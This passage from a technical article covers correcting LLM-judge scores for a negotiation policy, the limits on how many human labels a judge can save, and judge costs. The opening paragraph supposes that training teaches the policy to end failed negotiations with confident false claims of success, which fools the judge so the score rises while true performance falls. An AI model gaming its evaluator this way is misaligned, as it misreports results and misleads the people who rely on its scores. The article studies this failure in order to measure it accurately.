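Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 60% of the bicycle buyer's dialogues. The true success rate is then 0.40/0.75, or 53%. Suppose training then teaches the buyer to end failed negotiations with a confident claim of success, which lowers the judge's specificity to 0.60. If the measured rate is still 60%, the true rate is 0.20/0.55, or 36%. Even if the measured rate rose to 65%, the true rate would be 45%, so the buyer would have become worse while its score improved.

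Lee and colleagues' correction allows the share of good dialogues to change between the labelled sample and the test, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Training can break that assumption. In Wang's experiment with maths problems, the specificity of the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge fell from 55% to about 1%. The team therefore needs to draw a new labelled sample from the trained policy.

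A judge's error rates can also differ between two models when neither has trained against it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. A different correction, which used separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

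The new sample also has to be large enough. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad dialogues, and the judge scores a very large number of others. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the estimate of 53% has a 95% margin of about ±6 points. Having people label 200 randomly chosen dialogues, without using the judge, would give about ±7. If training lowers the judge's specificity to 0.60, the margin on the corrected estimate grows to ±11 points, while the margin from human labels alone stays at about ±7. The team would then do better to ignore the judge and average the human labels from a random sample.

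In general, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before this correction can beat using the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition for their method. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

For scores on a scale, such as goal completion, a simpler correction is to subtract the judge's average error. If the judge's scores average 7.8 over 2,000 dialogues, but on a labelled sample they average 1.5 points higher than people's scores, the corrected average is 6.3. Here too, the labelled sample must come from the policy under test.

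### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit for any unbiased way of combining a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts with a random sample of human labels. The judge can make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and people's. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested system succeeds, as long as that agreement is at least 50%. In that case each label is worth at most two. A team that would need 400 labels without a judge still needs at least 200, even if the judge scores a million dialogues for free.

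Suppose a buyer succeeds in 900 of 1,000 negotiations and the judge is wrong about 100 of them. If the judge correctly fails all 100 unsuccessful dialogues, its mistakes must be 100 successful ones that it also fails, so half of its 200 "fail" verdicts are wrong. A judge that passes every dialogue would also have 90% agreement, but it would save no labels.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, a judge could usually reduce the number of labels needed by well below half. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the reduction exceeded half only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Judging can also be easier than the task itself. For example, checking whether a buyer paid $150 or less is much easier than negotiating that price. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of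 two to a factor of four. A strong judge can therefore save more labels when grading a small dialogue policy than when grading a frontier model.

### Whether cost still justifies a weak judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues give 2026 prices for their two judges. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15. The table uses these prices and the lengths assumed earlier for Li and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens per call. The last column gives the cost of 1.23 million calls, the number of responses in Liu and colleagues' longest training runs.

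| Judge | 10,000 calls | 1.23 million calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $7 | $900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $165 | $20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,000 extra reasoning tokens | $315 | $39,000 |
| GPT-4 at its original price | $1,020 | $125,000 |

Cost is no longer a strong reason to use a weak judge in an experiment with 10,000 calls, where it amounts to $165. It still matters in a long GRPO run, where the stronger judge would add about $19,000. Reasoning widens the price gap, assuming the provider charges for reasoning tokens as output. The 1,000 extra tokens in the table, about as many as Liu and colleagues' distilled 8B judge used, nearly double the price of each score.

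The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If judging followed the same trend, scoring that cost $1,020 would cost about $6 two years later at the same quality. But researchers tend to switch to better judges instead of keeping the old quality. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, from October 2026, reports dropping Claude Sonnet 5 as a fourth judge because of the cost.

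A cheap judge can be stronger than GPT-4o-mini. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' held-out panel considerably more often.

Checking the policy periodically with a strong judge costs much less than using that judge for every reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the policy every 20 steps. On 1,000 test prompts over 600 steps, that takes 30,000 calls, or about $500 at the lengths assumed here. The signal from the policy's own probabilities needs no judge, so it could make these checks less frequent. If the team uses the strong judge's scores to decide when to stop training, people or a different judge should carry out the final test.
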